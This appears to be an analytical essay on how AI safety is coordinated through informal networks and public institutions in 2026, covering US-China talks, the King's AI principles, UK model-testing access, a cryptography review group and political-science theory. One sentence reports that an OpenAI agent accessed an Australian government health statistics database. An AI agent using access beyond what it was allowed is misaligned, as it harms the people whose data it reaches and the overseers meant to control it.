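Official talks resumed in 2026 at a much higher level. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart them at their May meeting in Beijing. Singer, who convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, thought conditions had improved since 2024. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had said its results were similar to his company's. Singer proposed that the governments compare testing methods but keep secret the prompts that extract sensitive information and the specialist biological knowledge that goes into the models. He also urged the United States to reject any deal that relaxed chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

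On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of incidents such as security threats, as part of a new "US-China AI dialogue", according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to create a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

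In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as one both countries were still establishing. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

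An incident-reporting channel is a sensible place to start. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues based on expert surveys and interviews, found that near-term cooperation was most feasible in areas such as incident reporting, shared risk categories and training, because nobody has to reveal sensitive technical details. The project treats informal diplomacy as a bridge to binding rules, not a replacement for them.

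The senior officials running the talks cover more issues than the experts of 2024 did. Bessent and He were also negotiating over tariffs, critical minerals and farm purchases, which makes it easier for either side to trade progress on AI for something else. So far the two governments have kept talking about AI despite their dispute over chips. The US Commerce Department announced new limits on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for coordination on safety. But neither side has yet had to give up much to keep talking.

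The unofficial dialogue also continued and became more visible. In the summer of 2026, Edelman and his Tsinghua counterpart, Xiao Qian, appeared on stage together at a UN conference in Geneva and described their seven years of talks. Hass said that some meetings had seemed to achieve nothing, while others had occasionally brought sudden advances. He expected the official talks to follow a similar pattern.

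### Dumfries House

King Charles III convened a meeting on 17 September 2026 at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation. The Ditchley Foundation organised it. A royal official said the King's role was to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate", and that he would not offer his own views.

The public learned of the guest list in pieces. Nine days before the meeting, when nobody had yet announced it, Stan's *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the King was convening about 30 senior figures from the AI industry. One anonymous source had named three guests: Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the Vatican. Il Foglio's *AI goes to court* (2026) reported that the organisers had still not released a final list a day before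 the meeting.

All three attended, as did OpenAI's chief financial officer Sarah Friar, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and representatives of Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026) reported that Buckingham Palace confirmed China was represented but gave no details. Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*, a Greek article drawing on the Wall Street Journal, cites Palace statements that the guests included the chair of China's expert committee on AI governance. Someone in that position is closer to government than a typical Track 2 participant.

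According to the Greek article, Britain used the King as part of an effort to present itself as an honest broker between the United States and China before taking over the G20 presidency. The meeting also gave ministers some of the benefits of a summit without requiring them to negotiate a declaration.

In his opening speech, the King asked the guests what "fundamental principles" should guide AI. He then took no part in the discussions, according to The Standard's *King Charles warns tech bosses of 'existential dangers' of AI* (2026). Huang spoke after him and disagreed with calls for an industry-wide slowdown. He thought each company should hold back its own product until it was safe, according to The Korea Times' *The king and AI*.

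The Ditchley Foundation then led confidential discussions on a common text, which it published at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December. The King said he had heard of robust debate and some disagreement along the way. Outsiders can read the final version, but the confidentiality of the drafting makes it hard to tell who objected to what or which proposals the participants dropped. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists the ten principles, which in shortened form are:

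1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the technological frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and must not go unchecked.
5. Humans must remain responsible when the stakes are highest.
6. The principles apply in both the physical and the digital world.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
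9. AI can and should create more opportunities for decent work.
10. It can and should extend the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

The full text is more specific in places. It says that humans must make any decision to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty, and must seriously consider each one rather than just sign it off. It also says there should be firm limits on biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human direction, and attacks on critical systems. These limits would require an international agreement. Separately, 21 countries and the European Union have called for international oversight.

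### What the principles commit anyone to

The principles are not legally binding. They include no enforcement or reporting requirement, and no company has formally signed them, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation states that it does not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system". Accounts differ on how far the companies endorsed the text. The BBC reported that they had agreed to it, while royal sources told the Press Association that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping to draft it and attending the reception. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, also publicly welcomed the principles.

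The principles may still affect the companies' reputations. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that critics could later quote them back at the companies. This would work best with the rule on life-and-death decisions, because a reporter could find out whether a person made the decision. It would be much harder to show that a company had been imprudent at the frontier. Huang and Dario Amodei could both accept the principle of prudence while disagreeing about whether companies should slow down together.

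The King called for the principles to be put into practice quickly and said they could never be the final word, according to HeadTopics' *King Charles warns little time to lose*. The next steps depend largely on governments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement for leaders to approve in Manchester in November 2027. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not keep deciding alone what happens, and that governments should start listening to the companies' own warnings.

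### A private request and the UK AI Security Institute

While the King was preparing to host AI companies in Scotland, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was losing access to some of their models. AISI usually tests leading models before release, but it depends on companies agreeing to provide them. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

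Politico reported an explanation later that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. The official called this the administration's policy for every new frontier model, although the US has not published its testing framework. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

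The request did not ban all British testing. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is compatible with a rule that American testers go first. Anthropic's announcement makes it plausible, though not certain, that the request explains the missing Mythos model. According to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the announcement said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report.

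The companies had good reason to comply with a request even if no law required it. Earlier in the year, the administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and refusing would have risked another dispute. AISI had less to bargain with. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" with developers allowed it to test a range of important models. These relationships had been enough while the US government did not object, but they gave AISI no right to insist on access when US officials wanted something else.

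Britain and the United States also belong to the same official network of testing institutes, which Britain coordinates. Their membership did not prevent the request, and the network's joint testing guidance was of little use to AISI for a model it could not obtain.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and would let developers share models with AISI before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The change followed lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister, according to the Telegraph, as cited in Coates's *UK best placed to lead on global AI safety rules*. If the reports are right, British officials regained access through the same sort of private contact that had led to its loss, and the arrangement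 again depends on US officials not objecting.

### Who controls entry, agenda and record

The cases differ most in who could decide to take part, what the participants discussed and what outsiders learned.

| | **Entry** | **Agenda** | **Record** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva meetings, 2023** | The Shaikh Group invited; companies could decline | Host and participants | Private; press sources revealed the meetings |
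| **Track 2 talks in Thailand, 2024** | Organisers and experts, many with government ties | Participants, after consulting officials | Participants chose what to tell reporters |
| **Official US-China talks, 2026** | The two governments | Senior officials and the presidents | Public statements and separate government accounts |
| **Dumfries House, 2026** | The King and the Ditchley Foundation | The King posed questions; participants drafted answers | Published principles; confidential drafting |
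| **White House request, 2026** | US officials chose which companies to ask | US officials | Press sources, company statements and AISI's letter to Parliament |

Hosts also shape the agenda by choosing whom to invite, because a company that is left out can't raise its objections. Huang was invited to Dumfries House, so the King's guests heard the case against a joint slowdown. In Geneva, the three large Chinese companies were absent, so nobody could say directly what they would accept.

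Some channels were also easier to leave than others. A guest could decline an invitation from the King or the Shaikh Group without losing permission to sell anything, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not assume the same when the White House asked them to withhold a model. AISI, which bore the consequences, was not a party to that request.

Participants in the Thailand talks asked DefenseScoop not to publish until the meeting ended, to "protect the process". Such a delay lets people speak freely and still gives outsiders an account later, although the participants choose what it includes. De Zoete had less freedom over what to disclose. He was writing to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, and had to acknowledge that his institute had not received Mythos 5.1.

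## The case for informal networks

Privacy was only one advantage the experts in Thailand gained by meeting unofficially. Political scientists have found other advantages in informal groups of states, and most of the theory behind the case for informal AI networks comes from their work.

### Why states choose informality

The political scientist Charles Lipson set out the basic argument in a 1991 article on why some international agreements are informal. A treaty makes a promise more believable because a government publicly stakes its reputation on it, often with its legislature's consent. The same features make treaties slow, visible and hard to change. Lipson argued that governments prefer informal agreements when they want to act quickly and quietly, avoid a fight over ratification, or keep the freedom to revise the terms or withdraw.

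One of his examples was the deal that ended the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy publicly offered not to invade Cuba, while his brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months. A treaty with those terms would have needed Senate approval and started an argument with Turkey and other allies, when the two governments had only days to avoid a war.

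Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, extended the argument from single agreements to groups that keep meeting. They expect states to use an informal group alongside a formal one when they are unsure what other states want or how a problem will develop. The informal group can try out a solution at little risk before a formal body carries it out. They expect states to use an informal group instead of a formal one when they want speed, flexibility, vague terms or weak enforcement. A government that does not yet know how burdensome a rule will be may join sooner if it can leave, though critics would call weak enforcement a defect.

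Informal groups also take little work or money to run. Members can issue a declaration without negotiating a treaty, and they have no headquarters to pay for. They keep more autonomy too, because there is no permanent staff that could develop aims of its own. Vabulas and Snidal give the example of the Shanghai Five. The presidents of China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan met every year from 1996. Old border disputes made the five states wary of deeper commitments, but they settled several of those disputes through the group.

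Small groups can also agree more easily, whatever their legal form. Informal organisations have 24 members on average and formal ones 37, according to Vabulas and Snidal. If every member has to consent to a decision and each is 95% likely to do so, independently of the others, a group of 37 will agree 15% of the time, a group of 24 will agree 29% of the time, and a group of five will agree 77% of the time. The real difference between formal and informal organisations is probably smaller, because governments influence one another and many formal bodies decide by majority vote. But a body that needs everyone's consent has good reason to start with fewer members.

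### How common and durable informal organisations are

To find their 149 informal intergovernmental organisations, Vabulas and Snidal started with the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a broad directory of non-profit international bodies, and kept the entries that met their three criteria. They then checked lists of alliances and global summits, searched diplomatic sources, asked experts and followed references from one group to another.

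Security is the main subject of 32% of the informal organisations, or about 48 groups, but of only 4% of formal ones. Another 25% deal mainly with broad political questions, compared with 14% of formal organisations. Vabulas and Snidal think that states often choose informal organisations for security because they guard their independence most closely in that area, want to keep some discussions confidential and work in coalitions that change with each crisis. Earlier scholars had expected states to choose binding institutions when the stakes were high.

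The number of informal organisations began to rise quickly in the 1980s, as better communications made it easier for governments to coordinate without a secretariat. The number of formal organisations levelled off in the 1990s. Informal groups have also lasted surprisingly well, given how easily their members can leave. By 2017, only 19 of the 149 (13%) had disappeared without a replacement. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, another political scientist, found that 178 of 528 formal organisations created since 1815 (34%) had ceased to exist. The G7 has lasted even though the hosts of its first summit, in 1975, planned it as a single event.

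This comparison probably makes informal groups look more durable than they are. They are younger on average and have had less time to fail, as Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge. A group that met privately three times, achieved nothing and dissolved is also much less likely to appear in a directory than one that still has a website. If the search missed 47 defunct groups, 66 out of 196 would have died, which is 34%, the same rate as for formal organisations. Nobody knows whether that many are missing, though it doesn't seem implausible for two centuries of diplomacy. Survival is also weak evidence of success, because a group that costs almost nothing to run can keep meeting without achieving much.

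The figures are therefore better evidence that states like using informal groups than that the groups solve problems. To judge whether they solve problems, it helps to follow a single case, the group that negotiated over Namibia. It is not among the 149 because Vabulas and Snidal left out coalitions that operate within formal bodies such as the United Nations.

### The Western Contact Group on Namibia

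South Africa had ruled Namibia, then called South West Africa, since the First World War. The UN General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate to govern the territory in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In January 1976, the Security Council demanded that it withdraw and allow UN-supervised elections, but it again did not comply. Many African states wanted mandatory economic sanctions, which Britain, France and the United States could veto. South Africa did not trust the UN to mediate because the General Assembly had recognised its opponent, the liberation movement SWAPO, as the sole representative of the Namibian people.

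In April 1977, the five Western members of the UN Security Council (Britain, France, the United States, Canada and West Germany) began negotiating as a contact group. No resolution had created the group. The five had trade and diplomatic ties with South Africa, and South Africa had to worry that they might stop blocking sanctions. They also worked with the neighbouring African states, which supported SWAPO and could press it to compromise. In February 1978, they brought South Africa and SWAPO to New York and carried proposals between them, since the two would not negotiate face to face.

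Under the plan they produced that April, a South African administrator would organise an election, but a UN representative had to be satisfied at each stage that the process was fair. South Africa would withdraw all but 1,500 of its troops before the vote. The plan left out Walvis Bay, a port that South Africa claimed, so that a dispute over one town would not delay everything else. South Africa accepted the plan in April and SWAPO in July.

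The five then had to bring their plan back to the Council because only the UN could send the mission the plan required. On 29 September 1978, in Resolution 435, the UN Security Council (1978) created a transition group to help ensure free and fair elections and declared South Africa's own elections in Namibia void. It also approved the Secretary-General's report on carrying out the plan, making the five governments' proposal a UN commitment. The Soviet Union could have vetoed the resolution but abstained.

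Jochen Prantl, a scholar of international relations, used the case of Namibia in a 2005 article to argue that such groups separate two jobs that the UN Charter seems to give to the Security Council. A few states work out a settlement, and the Council makes it legitimate. This gives those few states considerable power over everyone else. Vabulas and Snidal summarise Prantl as also arguing that contact groups are exclusive clubs that try to win concessions from states outside them.

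The contact group could not make South Africa carry out the plan. In April 1981, its members said in a communiqué that Resolution 435 was still a solid basis for independence. One speaker asked how the UN Security Council could avoid a confrontation if South Africa would not implement the resolution in good faith, according to the Council's official record. France, Britain and the United States vetoed sanctions that month. The General Assembly then held an emergency session and voted 117 to 0, with 25 abstentions, to urge sanctions, according to United Nations University's *Cases of Practice*.

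Namibia became independent only in March 1990. By then, the United States had mediated a separate deal between South Africa, Angola and Cuba that tied the settlement to the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola. Western countries had also imposed their own sanctions in the late 1980s, increasing the pressure on South Africa. But the contact group's work was still used, because Resolution 435 had created the UN mission that supervised the 1989 election.

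Defenders of the contact group can therefore credit it with a plan that the full Council had been unable to negotiate. Critics can reply that three of the mediators spent years protecting South Africa from sanctions, the penalty most likely to make it comply. Both are right about what happened, but they disagree about whether the Council would have imposed sanctions earlier without the group. That seems doubtful, because the three governments would have had vetoes either way.

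*Minilateral Mechanisms for Peacemaking* (International Peace Institute, 2025) reports that peacemakers have long used small informal coalitions. Economic officials use them too. *Concert Governance* (Hagebölling, 2021) describes how the G7 and G20 steer official bodies with wider memberships. G20 leaders first met to coordinate their response to the 2008 financial crisis. Two years later, Jonas Gahr Støre, then Norway's foreign minister, complained that the G20 was a "self-appointed group" whose membership the major powers had decided. The five Western states had also appointed themselves, but their plan needed a vote in a body where other states could reject it.

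### Acting on AI before there is a law

For AI companies, the argument is mostly that informal coordination can happen faster than legislation. A law that took two years to pass would come too late to help prevent the catastrophe that Dario Amodei feared within six to twelve months.

Informality also suits a technology that changes quickly. Vabulas and Snidal observe that rapid technological change makes formal agreements hard to settle, because states are unsure what they will need later. A private group can replace a test as soon as a new model makes it useless, whereas a legislature that has written the test into statute must amend the law.

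Both arguments assume that private rules will not delay public ones. Vabulas and Snidal note that some participants may use an informal organisation to block a formal one they would dislike. A company standard could give lawmakers a tested model to copy, but also a reason to do nothing. Its supporters would make a stronger case if they set a date for handing the work over to a public body.

Security research offers a narrower argument that doesn't depend on choosing between private rules and a law. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) contend that looking for weaknesses in encryption gives defenders time to act, and that American labs are not the only ones doing research. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Once a lab finds a flaw, someone has to decide within days whom to tell and how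 much to disclose. In November 2026, a group of cryptographers took on part of that work.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

Anthropic had been using unreleased models to look for weaknesses in lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two new American standards use lattices to resist attacks by future quantum computers. They are ML-KEM, which helps two parties establish a shared secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. On 16 November, Anthropic privately shared its results with several outside cryptographers. Many of those who later appeared as members of the review group had attended a lattice workshop at MIT around that time, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

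The website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group attracted wide attention on 29 November. It listed 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity and mostly work at universities such as Stanford and MIT. The group claimed no mandate from a government or standards agency, and no founder was named on the site. The members set out to review advances in code-breaking and advise on how to disclose a break, inform the people affected and prepare for future ones. The site gave no details of how they would choose cases or publish findings, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, which cited the news site CyberScoop.

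The next day, two weeks after Anthropic had shared the results, the Cryptography Incident Review Group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It concluded that the new attack was important in theory but posed no practical threat to the two standards at present. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer to break even their smallest versions, which makes it much worse than the best older attacks, and those are already impractical.

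The attack outperforms older ones only as each structured component of the encryption grows. The standards fix the component size at 256 and increase security by adding components, so the theoretical improvement does not carry over directly. The Cryptography Incident Review Group still expected others to improve the attack. It advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards at the highest security level they could support, and encouraged them to combine methods that rely on different mathematics.

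This was a useful check on a company with an interest in how the public saw its discovery. Anthropic also released the papers and proofs that day so that others could test them, according to its announcement, reproduced in Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului*. This meant other experts could check the reviewers' work too. Some members do have commercial ties, as The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) pointed out. One is a research partner at the venture capital firm a16z, and another is chief scientific officer of the cryptocurrency company Algorand. Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer whose post drew attention to the website, insisted that the group was independent of his employer.

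Official bodies followed soon after. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued the two standards, reaffirmed its confidence in them on 3 December, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave advice similar to the review group's, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Anthropic had also sent its drafts to the US government, so the official route was not blocked. But the informal group reached the public three days before NIST did, with a judgment that came from neither the company nor the government.

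Those days mattered because rumours were spreading quickly. Elon Musk repeated a claim that a lab had broken RSA, the older encryption method that protects much of the internet. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) found no public evidence of a practical break. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a coded fingerprint of the title of Anthropic's paper. By the next morning somebody had worked out the title from it, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

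Observers drew different lessons from the confusion. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, Knodel (2026) praised the review group and thought people should have waited for the disclosure, but noted the irony that announcing a body meant to calm such fears had fed them. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the labs for keeping quiet and called the situation "a clown show", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). In Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*, the computer scientist Toby Murray also criticised Anthropic for letting the speculation build. The company could have announced in mid-November that a review was under way and concerned lattices rather than RSA. That would have revealed little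 about the method, though it might have started different rumours.

### Which benefits depend on secrecy

The rumours about older encryption were exaggerated but had a real basis. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found other weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government and were withholding their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries. Three US agencies had judged that the recent discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

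The case for secrecy is strong here because publishing a working method before banks and governments have replaced the vulnerable systems could help attackers more than defenders. Replacing them will take time. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to newer encryption by several years and still do not expect to finish before the first half of 2027. But neither company named an outside reviewer for these findings, so the public has only their word and the government's that the danger is not immediate. A few members of the review group could in principle examine the methods in confidence and publish their conclusion.

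The lattice results needed to stay secret for less time. On 16 November, the outside cryptographers did not yet know whether the attack was practical, so publishing it could have been dangerous. Two weeks later they were confident that the attack was impractical, and Anthropic could release the proofs. Much of the group's speed came from factors other than secrecy: it had only 21 members, they already knew the subject, and they did not have to wait for anyone to appoint them.

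The Namibia negotiations were also partly private and partly public. South Africa and SWAPO could make offers more easily in private, because neither had to defend every tentative concession in public. But everyone knew that the contact group existed and who belonged to it, and the Council debated the finished plan. The group could get round the deadlock because it was small and its members had influence over both sides, and hiding its existence would not have helped.

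States can publish an informal agreement and still revise it easily and keep their national autonomy, because those advantages come from the fact that the agreement isn't binding. Vabulas and Snidal note that states may want to publicise their standards for nuclear-related exports while keeping the information needed to apply them away from people who might misuse it.

Even where lasting secrecy is necessary, an informal group may not be the only way to get it. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that strong formal organisations are well suited to protecting sensitive information. Vabulas and Snidal reply that states have created many informal groups on nuclear matters, where secrecy is most important. This is good evidence of what governments prefer, but not that informal groups keep secrets better, because governments may also choose them to avoid binding commitments.

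The Cuban deal is a harder case. Kennedy hid the promise about Turkey because allies and senators might have objected, not because it contained dangerous technical knowledge. An inspector can examine an attack on encryption without revealing publicly how it works, but Kennedy could not have told the Senate about the promise and kept the political benefit of hiding it. With nuclear war possibly days away, most people would probably accept that secrecy. AI companies negotiating over standards for months have a weaker case for it. They could publish their membership rules and the penalties for breaking a standard without revealing how to get around a model's safeguards.

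## The case for public institutions, and whether informal groups turn into them

When a private group publishes its rules, outsiders can read them but don't gain any say over them. People who want public institutions to coordinate AI safety think governments should set the standards, check that companies follow them and answer to the public for the result. In September 2026, more than 20 national leaders endorsed a version of this view.

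### The September declaration

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, now Norway's prime minister, launched the declaration on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signers wanted:

- companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators;
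- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region obtain expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The first list has 22 names but only 20 countries, because it includes both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the president of the European Commission. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were among them. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signers did not create an agency or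 define the thresholds, and their statement has no legal force.

Stubb said he would prefer a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but wanted to leave the form open so nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN. Enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek article that relays his interview with Politico, adds that Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the work. Støre had once criticised the G20 as self-appointed, but was now relying on it to help start an official institution.

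Singapore, which had signed, went further on 26 September, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that countries should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. In a framework convention, governments first agree on broad principles and set up institutions, then negotiate detailed obligations. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* compares the idea to the UN climate convention. Governments adopted that convention in 1992 and needed five more years to agree on their first binding emissions targets.

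Balakrishnan favoured the UN because every country belongs to it, and he wanted all states to have a meaningful role, including those without advanced models or much money. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he thought governments could begin with comparable tests and rapid cross-border incident reports while they disagreed about how to govern AI in the long run.

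The basic argument for a public mandate is that harm from AI can cross borders. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe unless they cooperate. Another argument is that developers have a conflict of interest. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, said that the organisation building a model should not be the only one to declare it safe. Governments have such conflicts too, because a state can invest in AI, build it, buy it and regulate it at the same time. Al Bannai acknowledged this tension when an interviewer raised it in Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026).

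Some supporters of public control doubt that a new institution is the right place to start. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that companies could carry on undisturbed during years of negotiation. He called on the EU and the United States, in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. His proposal doesn't need a treaty, but it leaves countries without strong regulators dependent on the EU and the United States.

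### Who should hear about an incident?

On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who had signed the declaration two days earlier, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. The UN Security Council met the same day for its first session on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

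Yoshua Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman asked for fast, accurate reporting and secure channels for sharing new threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without a common definition, a company that reports every attempted break-in will look more dangerous than one that reports only successful break-ins.

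At a cybersecurity conference in Singapore on 13 October, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, called for minimum testing standards and certified auditors, as in accounting. He said that sharing information about incidents was perhaps most important, and that it "cannot be done through ad hoc arrangements". The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that he pointed to a risk management framework proposed by the UN secretary-general as one way to oversee it.

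Arithmetic supports Gill. Six companies reporting separately to 50 governments would need 300 arrangements. A common reporting centre would need 56, one with each company and government. A common centre would also make it harder for a company to warn only the governments it needs.

Governments at the same conference were still relying on private requests. *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that K Shanmugam, Singapore's national security minister, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon and asked for immediate transparency and early warning of incidents. *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster* (Ng, 2026) reported that countries made similar requests of Anthropic and OpenAI behind closed doors. Shanmugam said countries depended on these companies and had to work with them, but he did not announce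 any duty for them to give early warning.

Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, argued the opposite on the same day. He said international institutions deliberated too slowly to manage cybersecurity and that "trusted and willing partners" should shape it instead. He also wanted those partners to share threat intelligence in real time, according to Zaobao's *网安与AI治理路线不同 美重伙伴合作 联合国中国倡全球协调*. Cairncross and Gill both wanted information shared quickly but disagreed about who should receive it.

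Cairncross has a good argument for limiting some information sharing. A centre open to every state would include governments that hack their rivals, and details of an unrepaired flaw would help them do it. But the centre could tell every affected country that an incident had happened and give the technical details to fewer people. Relying on trusted partners is also risky for Britain, since Cairncross's office reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

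Other US officials object to global institutions on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that elected representatives should regulate for their own people, and that a "global regulator" would not bring prosperity. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as rejecting any "globalist scheme of control". His argument works well for harm that stays within one country. But Australians affected by an American company's AI agent cannot vote for Congress, and their own parliament may struggle to regulate the company.

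International institutions have sometimes moved quickly. The IAEA opened in 1957, about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect the following month. They worked from voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents that the IAEA had published in January 1985. Those guidelines had not ensured a prompt warning about Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union publicly acknowledged only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout.

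### How an informal group can help or weaken an official forum

Supporters of informal coordination hope governments will try a voluntary rule, learn where it falls short and then make it law, as happened with the accident treaty. Critics fear that powerful members will be satisfied with the informal version and stop investing in anything wider.

A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Suppose an official forum would bring a powerful state benefits worth 10 and require money and concessions worth 6. With no alternative, the state joins. If an informal group of allies then provides 7 of those 10 in return for only 2, the official forum adds just 3 and still requires 6. The state loses interest, and countries outside the group lose the state's money and expertise even though they need the forum as much as before.

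But the group may also reduce the burden of taking part in the official forum. If its members have already shown that a rule works, other governments have less to argue about. If that burden falls from 6 to 2, the remaining benefit of 3 exceeds it, and the state has reason to take part in both.

When several bodies cover the same subject, powerful states can also choose the one most likely to produce the result they want, a practice called forum shopping. In a 2007 article, the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs argued that this fragmentation benefits powerful states because narrow, separate agreements make it harder for weaker states to join forces and trade support on one issue for concessions on another. If weaker states gain influence in one body, powerful states can move the work elsewhere.

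In 2014, the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described a broader pattern they called contested multilateralism. A coalition dissatisfied with an existing institution turns to another one, or creates a new one, whose rules conflict with or change the old rules. The coalition may include weak states and campaign groups as well as great powers. The threat of losing members can force the old institution to adapt, so leaving does not always damage it.

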